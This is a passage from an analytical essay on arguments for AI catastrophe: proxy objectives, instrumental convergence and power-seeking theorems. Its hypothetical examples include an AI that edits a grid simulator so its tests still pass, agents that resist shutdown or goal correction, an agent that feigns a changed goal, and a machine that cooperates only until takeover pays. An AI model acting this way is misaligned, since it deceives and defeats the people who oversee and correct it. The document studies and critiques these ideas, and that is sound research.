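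They prove this by building one. They begin with f, trim its highest and lowest values slightly, and add a thin spike at a state that people consider the worst possible. The spike reaches 1, higher than the proxy goes anywhere else, so a powerful enough AI will head for it. It can be as thin as they like, so random sampling will almost never hit it. (They add a second spike down to 0, but only because the model requires the function to reach both ends of the scale.)

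### Whether training would produce such a proxy

These existence theorems show that some dangerous function would pass the test of agreement, so a high score can't guarantee that a function is safe. They don't show how likely training is to produce a dangerous function.

Cross and colleagues admit that the proxy with the spike is "not particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible function. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions, which probably makes a spike in exactly the wrong place less likely. But Cross and colleagues point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has established which language corresponds to a real training process.

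The railway example is unnatural in the same way. An AI that learned to dislike delays would probably dislike crashes too, and one that learned that trains should turn would have been wrong about the other settings as well. It is hard to imagine training that would get three settings exactly right and still score a collision as perfect.

The mistakes in the land example are much easier to imagine. People leave out woodland because nobody has measured its value, or add things up because addition is simple. A district with no woodland, or with nothing except housing, is a bad result, even though these proxies are not catastrophic in Cross and colleagues' strict sense. A careless objective seems more likely to cause this sort of damage than to lead straight to the worst possible world.

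Optimisation also makes rare errors more important than they look. Suppose an AI scores a million plans, each with some random error, and picks the plan with the highest score. It will probably have overrated that plan, and the more plans it considers, the larger the error is likely to be. So a low average error is not very reassuring. But if the errors are small compared with the difference between a good plan and a disaster, the AI will still choose a good plan. We would need to know how large the errors are in unusual situations, and we can learn little about that from tests on ordinary ones.

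### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its proxy objective in a way its designers did not want, have been harmless. They then treat people's preferences as unknown and ask how much information about those preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI can, on average, maximise it safely.

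The objectives in this analysis are consequentialist, so they score outcomes regardless of how the AI brought them about. The true reward of an outcome, r*, is between −1 and 1. The AI has a proxy reward, r̂, which its designers chose before the AI learned how its environment works. The AI then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

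To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines:

- **Contemporary value, V₀.** This is the best expected true reward from a policy that someone chooses without knowing anything about the environment or about people's preferences. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie on the floor. It would be useless, but the world would stay much as it is.
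- **Primordial value, V̄.** This is the best expected true reward when a very capable AI maximises an objective that contains no information about people's preferences. If an untrained network scored the images from the robot's cameras, a superintelligent robot might rearrange the world to produce whatever strange images scored highest.

The argument is meant for situations where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is much higher. The safety threshold, V†, lies somewhere between the two, and an expected true reward below it counts as catastrophic. This is a lower bar for catastrophe than Cross and colleagues', since the AI only has to do much worse than a robot lying on the floor, not bring about the worst possible world.

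One of the paper's examples is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If it did nothing, the grid would run as it does today, and if it acted at random, it would struggle to get any change accepted. Suppose its proxy rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because equipment shuts down to protect itself when a sensor reading gets too high. The AI raises the limits so that equipment shuts down less often, and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Engineers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but the paper argues that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

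The main theorem is that if the AI's expected true reward is at least V†, then

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, the number of bits the proxy contains about what people want. On the right, p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has some probability of being achieved by an AI that understands its environment and aims for that outcome, averaged over the environments the AI might be in, and p is the highest of these averages. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. D is large when the second probability is tiny and the first is not.

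The theorem also requires that the true rewards of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that what people value be independent of what is attainable.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if every outcome is either safe or unsafe and either attainable or not. The proxy ranks all the outcomes, and the AI goes down the list until it finds one it can attain. Its designers don't know which one that will be. If each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, the AI will typically go through about a million before it stops. So the designers need to put something like a million safe outcomes at the top, and the proxy must contain enough information to pick them all out. This is where the factor of 1/p comes from, while D reflects the information needed to identify each one.

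The bound can be easy or hard to meet, depending on the numbers. Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which would fit easily on a phone. For the coding agent, however, an outcome is a whole history of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of terabytes. But for D to be that large, safe outcomes must be extremely rare. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 must shrink by a factor of four for each extra bit in D, so a D of one terabyte would require about eight trillion such reductions.

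### Objectives learned from data

Marklund and colleagues hold that their theorem on incomplete objectives covers those an AI learns as well as handwritten ones, because it sets a limit on information regardless of how that information arrives.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the main example. People compare pairs of outputs, developers train a neural network to predict which output they will prefer, and the network's predictions become the reward. Everything the network learns about people's preferences in this way comes from the comparisons, so if the data fit into k bits, the finished objective can't contain more than k bits about the true reward. A better learning algorithm can use more of this information but can't add to it. The same limit applies to a written set of principles, or to a mixture of principles, code and feedback.

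This part of the argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the limit is too low. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and regret. By the same reasoning, any of this information that reaches the objective counts towards the total, and the comparisons may be only a small part of that total.

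### How realistic the conditions are

The condition that rewards are independent is the hardest to accept. If it held, knowing that one blackout is bad would give no information about whether a blackout one minute longer is also bad. People and neural networks both generalise from one case to similar ones, and could not learn preferences otherwise.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalisation. It divides outcomes into independent categories, and all outcomes in a category have the same true reward. The bound keeps the same form, but p now measures how easily an AI could attain some outcome in a category, which may be much easier than attaining a particular outcome.

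They argue that this would not help much. If similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable, a category is no easier to attain than a single outcome within it. That is a strong assumption. Suppose a category contains 1,000 outcomes, and each independently has a one in a thousand chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%, so the factor of 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" seems attainable in nearly every environment we might plausibly be in.

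However, that category helps only if the proxy identifies it correctly. The grid's designers thought they were rewarding a reliable grid, but they rewarded a low count of outages and a passing grade from a simulator that the AI could edit. A person would see at once that tampering with the simulator does not make the grid safer. Whether a learned objective would also classify such tricks correctly, including ones no person has thought of, seems to matter more than the number of bits. The theorem does not settle this, because it assumes either no generalisation or perfect generalisation within fixed categories.

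The model's assumption that people's preferences are independent of what is attainable is also doubtful. People have spent thousands of years arranging the world to suit themselves, and they tend to want things they have some chance of getting. Good outcomes may therefore be easier to attain than the model implies.

Finally, the theorem describes an AI that knows its environment perfectly and fully maximises an objective that never changes. Marklund and colleagues show that an AI with limited capabilities can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy, and they leave open whether updating the objective during use would prevent catastrophe. They also note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Such a model is not explicitly maximising anything once deployed, so the theorem would apply to it only if it behaved as though it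 were maximising a fixed objective, which is the first premise.

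## Why different goals lead to similar means

The planner in the land example cut down the woodland because it could use the land. A factory that poisons a river also has an objective that ignores something people value, but killing the fish doesn't increase its output. If somebody fitted a free filter, the factory would produce just as much as before.

Harm is harder to prevent when it helps an AI achieve its goal than when it is a by-product. An AI has no reason to resist a remedy for a by-product unless the remedy hinders its goal. If the harm helps, preventing it does hinder the goal, so the AI has a reason to get round anyone who tries. It may even have a reason to harm people who own nothing it needs, because they could switch it off.

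### What the thesis claims

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would increase an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Omohundro's similar list of drives also includes using resources efficiently and protecting whatever the system uses to measure its own utility.

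Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a more exact definition. Take a large set of utility functions, and let πₖ be the best policy an agent can find for the function Uₖ. Let X be a class of policies, such as all those that involve gathering more resources. Then X is instrumentally convergent if

πₖ ∈ X for at least 90% of the functions Uₖ

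The set contains every utility function that a program of 20 to 1,000 bits can express, except those that would take too long to compute or plan with. Nobody has done the count, the 90% figure is arbitrary, and the condition in the entry only has to look true "in an intuitive sense".

Its opening example shows why that might be enough. Someone lands on a distant planet and finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. They can't tell whether the builders wanted cars or computers, but they can tell that something intelligent built it, because many projects require moving matter and energy efficiently.

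Philosophers have long argued that people with different goals have reason to want some of the same things. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* compares the instrumental convergence thesis with John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which a reasonable person would want whatever their conception of a good life. Kant argued that everyone has a reason to want a world where people help each other, because everyone sometimes needs help. But on this reading, Kant's argument is about agents with limited abilities, and a superintelligence might need very little help.

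### Self-preservation

An agent with a goal about the future usually has a reason to keep itself running, as in Omohundro's example of the chess machine. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, extends that example. The chess robot's makers tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug it. If the robot believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Nothing in its utility function counts against murder, so it becomes "a killer out of the drive for self-protection".

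Suppose the robot expects to play 10,000 more games unless someone unplugs it tonight, which has a 10% chance of happening. On average, it would lose 1,000 games to that risk, so it would give up nearly that many to remove the risk. The robot has a strong motive and no scruples, but what it does also depends on what it could do without being stopped. Killing a roboticist might bring the police, who would also unplug it, so it might do better to hide a copy of itself or persuade everyone that it is useful.

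The reasoning fails for some goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) imagines an agent that wants only to die and can do so immediately. A more ordinary exception is an agent that can leave its work to something else. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself or move to another machine, so it may not care whether any particular copy survives. If the robot's goal were for somebody to play good chess, it could accept being replaced by a better player.

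### Keeping the same goals

Such an agent cares more that its successor has the same goal. If a paperclip maximiser lets its programmers turn it into a cake maximiser, it can expect the future to contain fewer paperclips. That is worse by its present standards, so it has a reason to resist. Bostrom considers this motive to preserve its goal in a sense even more fundamental than survival. The motive applies only to final goals, and an intelligent agent will readily change its instrumental goals as it learns more.

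This part of the thesis bears most directly on the fifth premise, that people may find the mistake hard to correct. Giving an AI a better objective means changing its final goal, and the AI would judge that change by its current objective, including whatever its designers got wrong.

Omohundro recognised three exceptions:

- An agent may have preferences about its own utility function. For example, it might have the final goal of becoming the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion.
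- Storing the utility function may use a large share of the agent's resources. It could then gain by deleting parts that will probably never affect a decision.
- Changing its goals may help it deal with others. An agent that visibly acquires a taste for revenge can deter attackers, even if taking revenge would be costly.

Bostrom gives a similar list and points out that an agent could get better deals by making promise-keeping a final goal. He adds that other people may care what an agent's goals are, which gives the agent a reason to change its goals to please or frustrate them. A paperclip maximiser might let its programmers change its goal if they would otherwise destroy it. But this reason lasts only while the programmers can still destroy it, and the agent might prefer to pretend that its goal had changed.

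Gallow describes an agent with two buttons that wants only to press the left one as often as possible. Each press of the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button changes its goal back. If the agent protects its present goal, it can never press the left button. It does better to accept the change, since it will then press the right button, regain its original goal and press the left button again.

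### Whether rationality requires keeping a goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more general objection in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish choosing suitable means to an end from choosing ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on agents choosing suitable means, and they argue that an agent that abandons its goal does not fail to take the means required for any goal it has.

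In one of their examples, as a critic simplifies it, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will stop wanting to paint the wall and never finish it. She knows this and doesn't press the button. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and does nothing towards it on the second, when she no longer has it. So, according to the argument, she is not irrational at any time.

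The critic replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she must keep that goal to get one. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan answered that she can take her present goal into account and still consider its failure irrelevant in a future where she no longer has it. Southan accepts that keeping a goal normally makes success more likely and is usually rational. Southan claims only that giving up a goal is not irrational, not that AI systems will do so.

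Another participant in the discussion wrote down two ways an agent might score the future. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

E[Σ V₀(sₜ)]  and  E[Σ Vₜ(sₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, V₀ is the agent's present goal, and Vₜ is its goal at time t. An agent that maximises the first quantity judges every future state by its present goal, so it has a reason to keep that goal. An agent that maximises the second has a reason to adopt a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan says that the argument assumes neither, because giving up a goal need not satisfy anything.

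The critic seems to be right about the maximisers in the first premise. A paperclip maximiser gives a lower score to a future with fewer paperclips, regardless of what it will want by then. If two actions each produce ten paperclips today and one of them also makes the agent want cakes, the agent is indifferent between them only if it ignores how many paperclips will be made later. But Southan, Ward and Semler have a point against the broader claim that any rational agent, however alien, would protect its goals. Whether an AI does so depends on how it evaluates the future, which its intelligence does not determine.

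### Self-improvement and resources

Better planning and faster computation help with most goals, so Omohundro expects goal-seeking systems to study how they work and improve their own design. Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of π. If it can calculate a trillion digits a year and will run for 100 years, spending the first year doubling its speed would raise its total from 100 trillion digits to 198 trillion.

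Self-improvement takes time, though, and some goals are urgent. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. If the trip takes 20 minutes, an hour of self-improvement would delay the milk even if it made the trip instant. For the same reason, the agent shouldn't develop new technology or hoard resources. It could still be dangerous, because it might knock people over on the way and would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before it got back.

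The case for acquiring resources is even simpler, because every computation and physical action uses some space, time, matter and energy. Arbital considers four agents with very different goals. A paperclip maximiser and a diamond maximiser both need raw materials and energy. A superintelligence that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people could support more of them with more resources. Even an agent that only wants to keep one button pressed for as long as possible would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them.

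The π machine is in the same position, since π has infinitely many digits and another computer would always help it calculate more of them. Bostrom concludes that in many situations the machine would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself or its goals. In a passage from his 2014 book that Gallow quotes, Bostrom writes that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources.

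An objective that gives something enough weight can protect it. Someone who treasures an oak tree won't cut it down for wood, even if doing so would serve most other goals. The thesis is about a wide range of goals, so, as Sharadin points out, a single goal for which it fails does not refute it. Among the exceptions here, agents that want to die are rare, and pairs of mind-altering buttons are even rarer. The milk example is a more serious limit, because people give machines many short tasks. The reasoning works best for long-term goals that more effort can always advance.

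### From useful to catastrophic

Even if resources are useful for nearly every goal, an AI will not necessarily seize them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try, because the money isn't worth the time it would take and the attempt would probably fail. Pursuing something is rational only if it is better than the alternatives, given the drawbacks and the risk of failure. People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain some advantage. Gallow notes that this can mean either that the advantage would be worth having or that it would be rational to pursue it, and that only the second lets us predict what the AI will do.

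Arbital makes much the same point in support of the thesis. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco would get you there, but so would paying $400. Arbital's definition therefore requires that the best policy be in X, a class of policies, not just that X be better than doing nothing. Whether the best policy is in X depends on how broadly X is described. "Acquire resources" is so broad that few ambitious plans could do without it, while "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is probably never the best plan.

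The broad version has a weakness too, because it covers renting a server for an afternoon. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, therefore separates three claims:

| Claim | What it means for money |
|---|---|
| Having something would help with a wide range of goals | Most people could use more money |
| A wide range of agents will probably pursue it | Most people work for pay |
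| They will probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity | Most people would seek total control over everyone else |

Only the last claim would establish the fourth premise, and it is plainly false of people. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he were guaranteed to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people don't find world domination appealing, so fear of failure isn't the only thing that keeps them from seeking it.

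One reply is that a superintelligence could acquire wealth or technology much more easily than Gallow could, so the drawbacks that deter people would not deter it. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about what the AI wants. The orthogonality thesis gives us reason to avoid such assumptions. For all we know, the AI might strongly dislike some part of the process.

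That is a good answer if we know nothing about the AI's goal, but once we specify one, we can often say something about what the AI would give up by acquiring resources. The π machine would give up only the digits it could have calculated in the meantime. If greater intelligence lets it take over a data centre in a day instead of a decade, it gives up fewer digits. It also has no other goals to hold it back, so it would not mind the boredom of making money or feel sorry for the data centre's owners.

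A machine built to calculate as many digits as possible would still take the risk of failure into account. Suppose it could calculate 10¹⁵ digits by cooperating with people. If it tried to take over the world, it would calculate 10¹⁸ digits if it succeeded and none if it failed. It would cooperate while its chance of success was below one in a thousand, and attack once the chance was higher. Bostrom warned that such a machine would behave well while that produced the most digits, and then "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

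This also answers Waser and Hall, who expect powerful AI to behave well because cooperation benefits it. Arbital imagines a paperclip maximiser that could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as fast as possible and converting everything it reached. If trading with people and respecting their property would produce far fewer, trade is not its best policy, even though it is better than doing nothing. But Arbital assumes the superintelligence is "initially unopposed". If people or other AI systems could defend themselves, trade may well be the better policy.

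So the fourth premise depends on how powerful the AI is and how badly its goals differ from ours. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. An AI could be dangerous in the way the argument requires if it gave far too little weight to humanity losing control. It could also be dangerous if it gave this a reasonable weight but valued something else very highly, and could gain enough of that thing to outweigh the loss. Suppose an AI scores human disempowerment at minus one million and every trillion digits of π at plus one. It will respect human control only until overriding it would yield more than a million trillion extra digits.

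Thorstad doubts that AI developers will make mistakes this large. Language models understand moral considerations well, and when Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, and an engineer writing a one-line objective could not assume that a machine would understand this. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do, because a machine whose only goal was a fast cure could give the same answer if it expected people to switch it off otherwise.

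### What it means to promote a goal

Sharadin thinks the argument has a gap at an earlier stage, in the idea that resources help with a goal at all. In Sharadin's reconstruction, Bostrom's argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals.
2. Acquiring extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal a superintelligence might have.
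3. So almost any superintelligence has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

Sharadin accepts the first step, as nearly all philosophers do in some form. For example, putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. But the second step can't be assessed without knowing what "promotes" means. Sharadin considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal. He argues that neither supports the second step, and that accepting either weakens the case for alarm.

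We might say that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that depends on what we compare the action with. Buying a fleet of lorries makes the milk more likely to arrive than staying at home does, but less likely to arrive soon than walking to the store does. And if an agent is already almost certain to succeed, even vast resources can hardly raise the probability further.

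For a maximiser, however, we don't need to talk about reasons. We only need to ask whether seizing resources has a higher expected utility than everything else it could do. For the π machine it does, because more computers mean more digits. Sharadin's objection is stronger against the claim that almost any superintelligence has a reason to take extreme amounts of resources. Even if that claim were true, we could conclude little from it, since an agent can have a reason to do something and a much better reason not to.

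### Whether the thesis predicts anything

In October 2026, Arepo argued in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have yielded a meaningful prediction. Arepo suspects that no definition can fix this, and thinks that even on the most favourable interpretation, the thesis is a poor model of how AI behaves. Yet it still seems to strongly influence people's estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. Arepo also places it among sweeping predictions that people made before they had any evidence, which Arepo says have rarely come true.

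Arbital's entry, which is about a decade older, answers part of this criticism. Its definition includes a threshold, and it explains how to refute a claim of convergence by finding a policy outside the set X that serves most goals better than any known policy inside it. But it also states that such claims describe the whole range of possible agents and are not forecasts, since developers might deliberately build an agent that does not seek resources.

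That limits how far anyone can use the thesis to predict a takeover. Developers don't choose an AI's goals by picking short programs at random, so even if 90% of short programs described goals that favour seizing resources, training might nearly always produce goals from the other 10%, or almost never. Gallow also assumes randomly chosen desires and finds that even then decision theory supports only some of the items on Bostrom's list.

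The thesis can still lead to predictions when someone adds details about a particular system. For example, we might predict that an agent given a long task will disable its off switch more often if shutdown would leave the task unfinished than if the task is already done. An experiment could show this prediction to be false.

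## Mathematical results on power-seeking

The count in Arbital's definition is impractical for the real world, but in a simplified world researchers can work out exactly which goals favour which actions. They have used such worlds to prove theorems about resources, shutdown and power. Most of the disagreement is over what the theorems imply about real AI systems.

### A universe divided into regions

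In the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent assigns resources to regions and acts in each of them. Its actions can use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states.

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and could extract resources from it without using up more than it gains. If those resources would let it achieve more elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region, because any strategy that leaves the region alone does worse than one that extracts its resources and uses them elsewhere.

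Even if the agent cares slightly about the region, it still takes the region's resources when they would add more utility elsewhere than the region could lose. For example, it takes them if they would add 6 units elsewhere and the region's best and worst states differ by 5.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by region. It can burn a bit for energy, which destroys the bit, or spend energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people live in a region that reads 1010 and want it to stay that way. If the agent gives their region no weight, it will burn nearly all of the region's bits, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to spend the energy on. If it gives the region a high weight, it will try to turn the pattern into 1111.

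Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent would use up what it is indifferent to. He compares this to his own grinding of coffee beans, whose welfare matters little to him. He also points out that the model takes the weights as given, and that human designers would naturally give the human region a high weight. The agent would then have an incentive to move resources into that region.

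That addresses the worry about an AI that is indifferent to people. It doesn't help the people who liked 1010, because an objective that gives a high weight to the wrong feature of their region is still mistaken. But whether designers would make such a mistake is a question about the second premise, and the theorem assumes an answer to it.

The agent in this model also stands outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes self-preservation awkward to study.

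### A formula for power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use a Markov decision process in which being shut down is a state like any other. They start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest discounted sum of rewards that an agent can expect if it starts in state s. The power of that state is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

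R(s) is the reward for being in s, and E is an average over reward functions from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the rest of the sum into an average per step, which stops it growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an AI can either shut down permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it enters a corridor, then must go into one of three rooms and remain there. The reward for each state is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1.

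Once the AI is off, it receives the same reward at every step. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the power of the off state is 1/2. From the corridor, the AI can choose the room with the highest reward. The highest of three uniform random numbers is 3/4 on average, so the power of the corridor is 3/4. With n rooms, the corridor's power would be n/(n + 1).

How often the AI would choose to stay on depends on how far-sighted it is. If it is far-sighted, with γ close to 1, one step in the corridor hardly matters, so it compares only the places where it could end up, which are the three rooms and the off state. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. An extremely short-sighted AI would compare only the corridor with the off state, and would stay on half the time.

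### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 3/4 depends on the assumption that rewards are random and uniform. A different distribution could reverse the result. If we knew that the AI was rewarded only for being off, shutting down would always be optimal, and the off state would have more power than the corridor under the formula.

Turner and colleagues therefore count permutations, which are the ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards to different states. Suppose the off state is worth 10 and the three rooms are worth 3, 2 and 1. (We can leave out the corridor because it makes no difference to a far-sighted agent.) There are 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four places. Shutting down is optimal in the 6 where the off state gets the 10, and staying on is optimal in the other 18, where one of the rooms gets it.

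An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with an alternative, if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the action as favour the alternative, not counting ties. This is a weak sense of "most", since an even split is enough. If all four rewards are equal, for instance, every permutation is a tie, so the count is 0 to 0.

The same definition works for a probability distribution over reward functions, so nobody needs to know which reward function the AI will have. But it treats every permutation as equally important. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely in practice, and much of the later criticism concerns this point.

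### The theorems and why they hold

The main step in the proofs is to swap two rewards. If the AI strictly prefers shutting down, the off state has a higher reward than any room. Swapping the rewards of the off state and the first room gives the first room the highest reward, so the AI prefers to stay on. Every reward function that favours shutdown thus has a partner that favours staying on. No two have the same partner, because repeating the swap recovers the original function. So at least as many functions favour staying on as favour shutdown. The off state can also be swapped with the second or third room, so each function that favours shutdown has three partners, which explains the ratio of 18 to 6.

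The general theorem compares two actions, a and b, in any finite Markov decision process. Here, a future is a count of the agent's visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose we can turn every future available after b into one available after a by swapping pairs of states. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions now. Then a is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. Under similar conditions, a also leads to more power for most reward functions.

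This theorem has a strict requirement that the futures match step by step. Even the three-room example fails it, because the AI spends a step in the corridor if it stays on but not if it shuts down. Turner and colleagues therefore prove another theorem for agents that maximise their long-run average reward. This second theorem only requires the places where the agents end up to match, so it applies to many more environments.

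Therefore, if an agent could stay for ever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. The agent may still visit that state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering.

Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. So a far-sighted agent would avoid dying immediately under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

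### Where power and good decisions come apart

The optimal action is not always the one that leads to more power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in a small environment with uniform random rewards. Going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east to one with power 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. Seeking power can be a detour, just as going to a central railway station is a detour for people whose destination is on a local bus route, even though the station connects to more places than the bus stop.

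The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. One possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues describe a state with an astronomical number of actions, of which one leads to outcome 3, another to outcome 4, and all the rest to outcome 5. A perfect planner can choose among all three outcomes. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly find only outcome 5, and would be better off in a state where half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. For such cases, Turner and colleagues offer a version of the formula that replaces the best policy with the one the agent would actually use.

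"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that its theorems cover only agents that observe the whole state of a finite world and act optimally in it, whereas most real tasks hide part of the state and trained systems are rarely optimal. The paper conjectures, without proving it, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also doesn't claim to prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

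### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if the theorems applied to real AI, they would support only the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown. Someone who fears an AI takeover has to show that these systems would try to disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown matters mainly as an answer to people who say we could simply switch them off.

An AI can also seek power, as the formula defines it, with good intentions. An AI with the goal of saving the whales would be better able to do so if it stayed on and kept its options open. This would count as seeking power, even though nobody would have lost anything. Keeping options open might even give an AI a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs, since a world without people could offer it fewer interactions to choose from.

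The objection is right about the fourth premise. The theorems compare options that somebody has already described, and the example with three rooms contains no people. To conclude that an AI would disempower people, we would also have to assume that people control something the AI needs or could stop it, and that the AI could overcome them without losing too much.

Shutdown still matters to the argument, because the fifth premise is that people may find a mistake hard to correct. An AI with a bad objective can be dangerous if it resists shutdown, even if it doesn't seek control over humanity.

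### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection uses the counting argument against itself. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The AI can move between any two of these states but can never leave the network. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland has seven states and there are still three rooms, a far-sighted AI with random rewards will choose Dreamland with probability 7/10. By the same reasoning, most reward functions now favour going to sleep. The AI's power is 7/8 in Dreamland and 3/4 in the corridor.

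Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive replies. They can accept that most AI systems would enter Dreamland, in which case there is an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated AI would regard all the dreams as much the same, and so would not enter Dreamland just because it offers many of them. He sympathises with the second reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict behaviour by counting states.

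The second reply seems correct for the maximisers in the argument about AI. A paperclip maximiser doesn't care whether it is counting sheep or goats, because neither makes any paperclips, and for the same reason seven dreams are worth no more to it than one. It would care about the differences between the three rooms if they were factories with different outputs.

But this reply assumes that the AI has a goal about the outside world, as the narrower version of the first premise does. The theorem treats each state on a given list as something the AI might value separately, so the result depends on how finely we divide the world into states. Unless we know something about which differences the AI cares about, we have no reason to prefer a list with one shutdown state to a list with seven.

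### Whether permutations tell us about training

Thorstad also objects that an AI maximises the reward function it has, regardless of what permutations of that function would favour. If it values the off state at 10 and the rooms at 3, 2 and 1, it will shut down. Eighteen of the 24 permutations would have led it to stay on, but that matters only if it could easily have ended up with one of those instead.

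Thorstad compares this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values the first at 1 and the second at −100. Swapping these numbers would give him the values of a robber, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

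Similarly, an AI that learns values from a great deal of reasonably good data doesn't get them by shuffling. Thorstad adds that the theorems assume nothing about the AI's designers, and show at most that designers have to exercise some judgement, which they already intend to do. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions, but that we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

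*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) brings the earlier theorems closer to trained systems by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent's decisions be retargetable, which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can readily redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to another.

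The three rooms show why this is enough. Suppose an AI chooses among its four possible destinations by their rewards alone, ignoring which destination is which. Even if it often makes mistakes, it will pick each destination equally often across all the permutations, and so stay on three times out of four. The same is true of an AI that always seeks the lowest reward.

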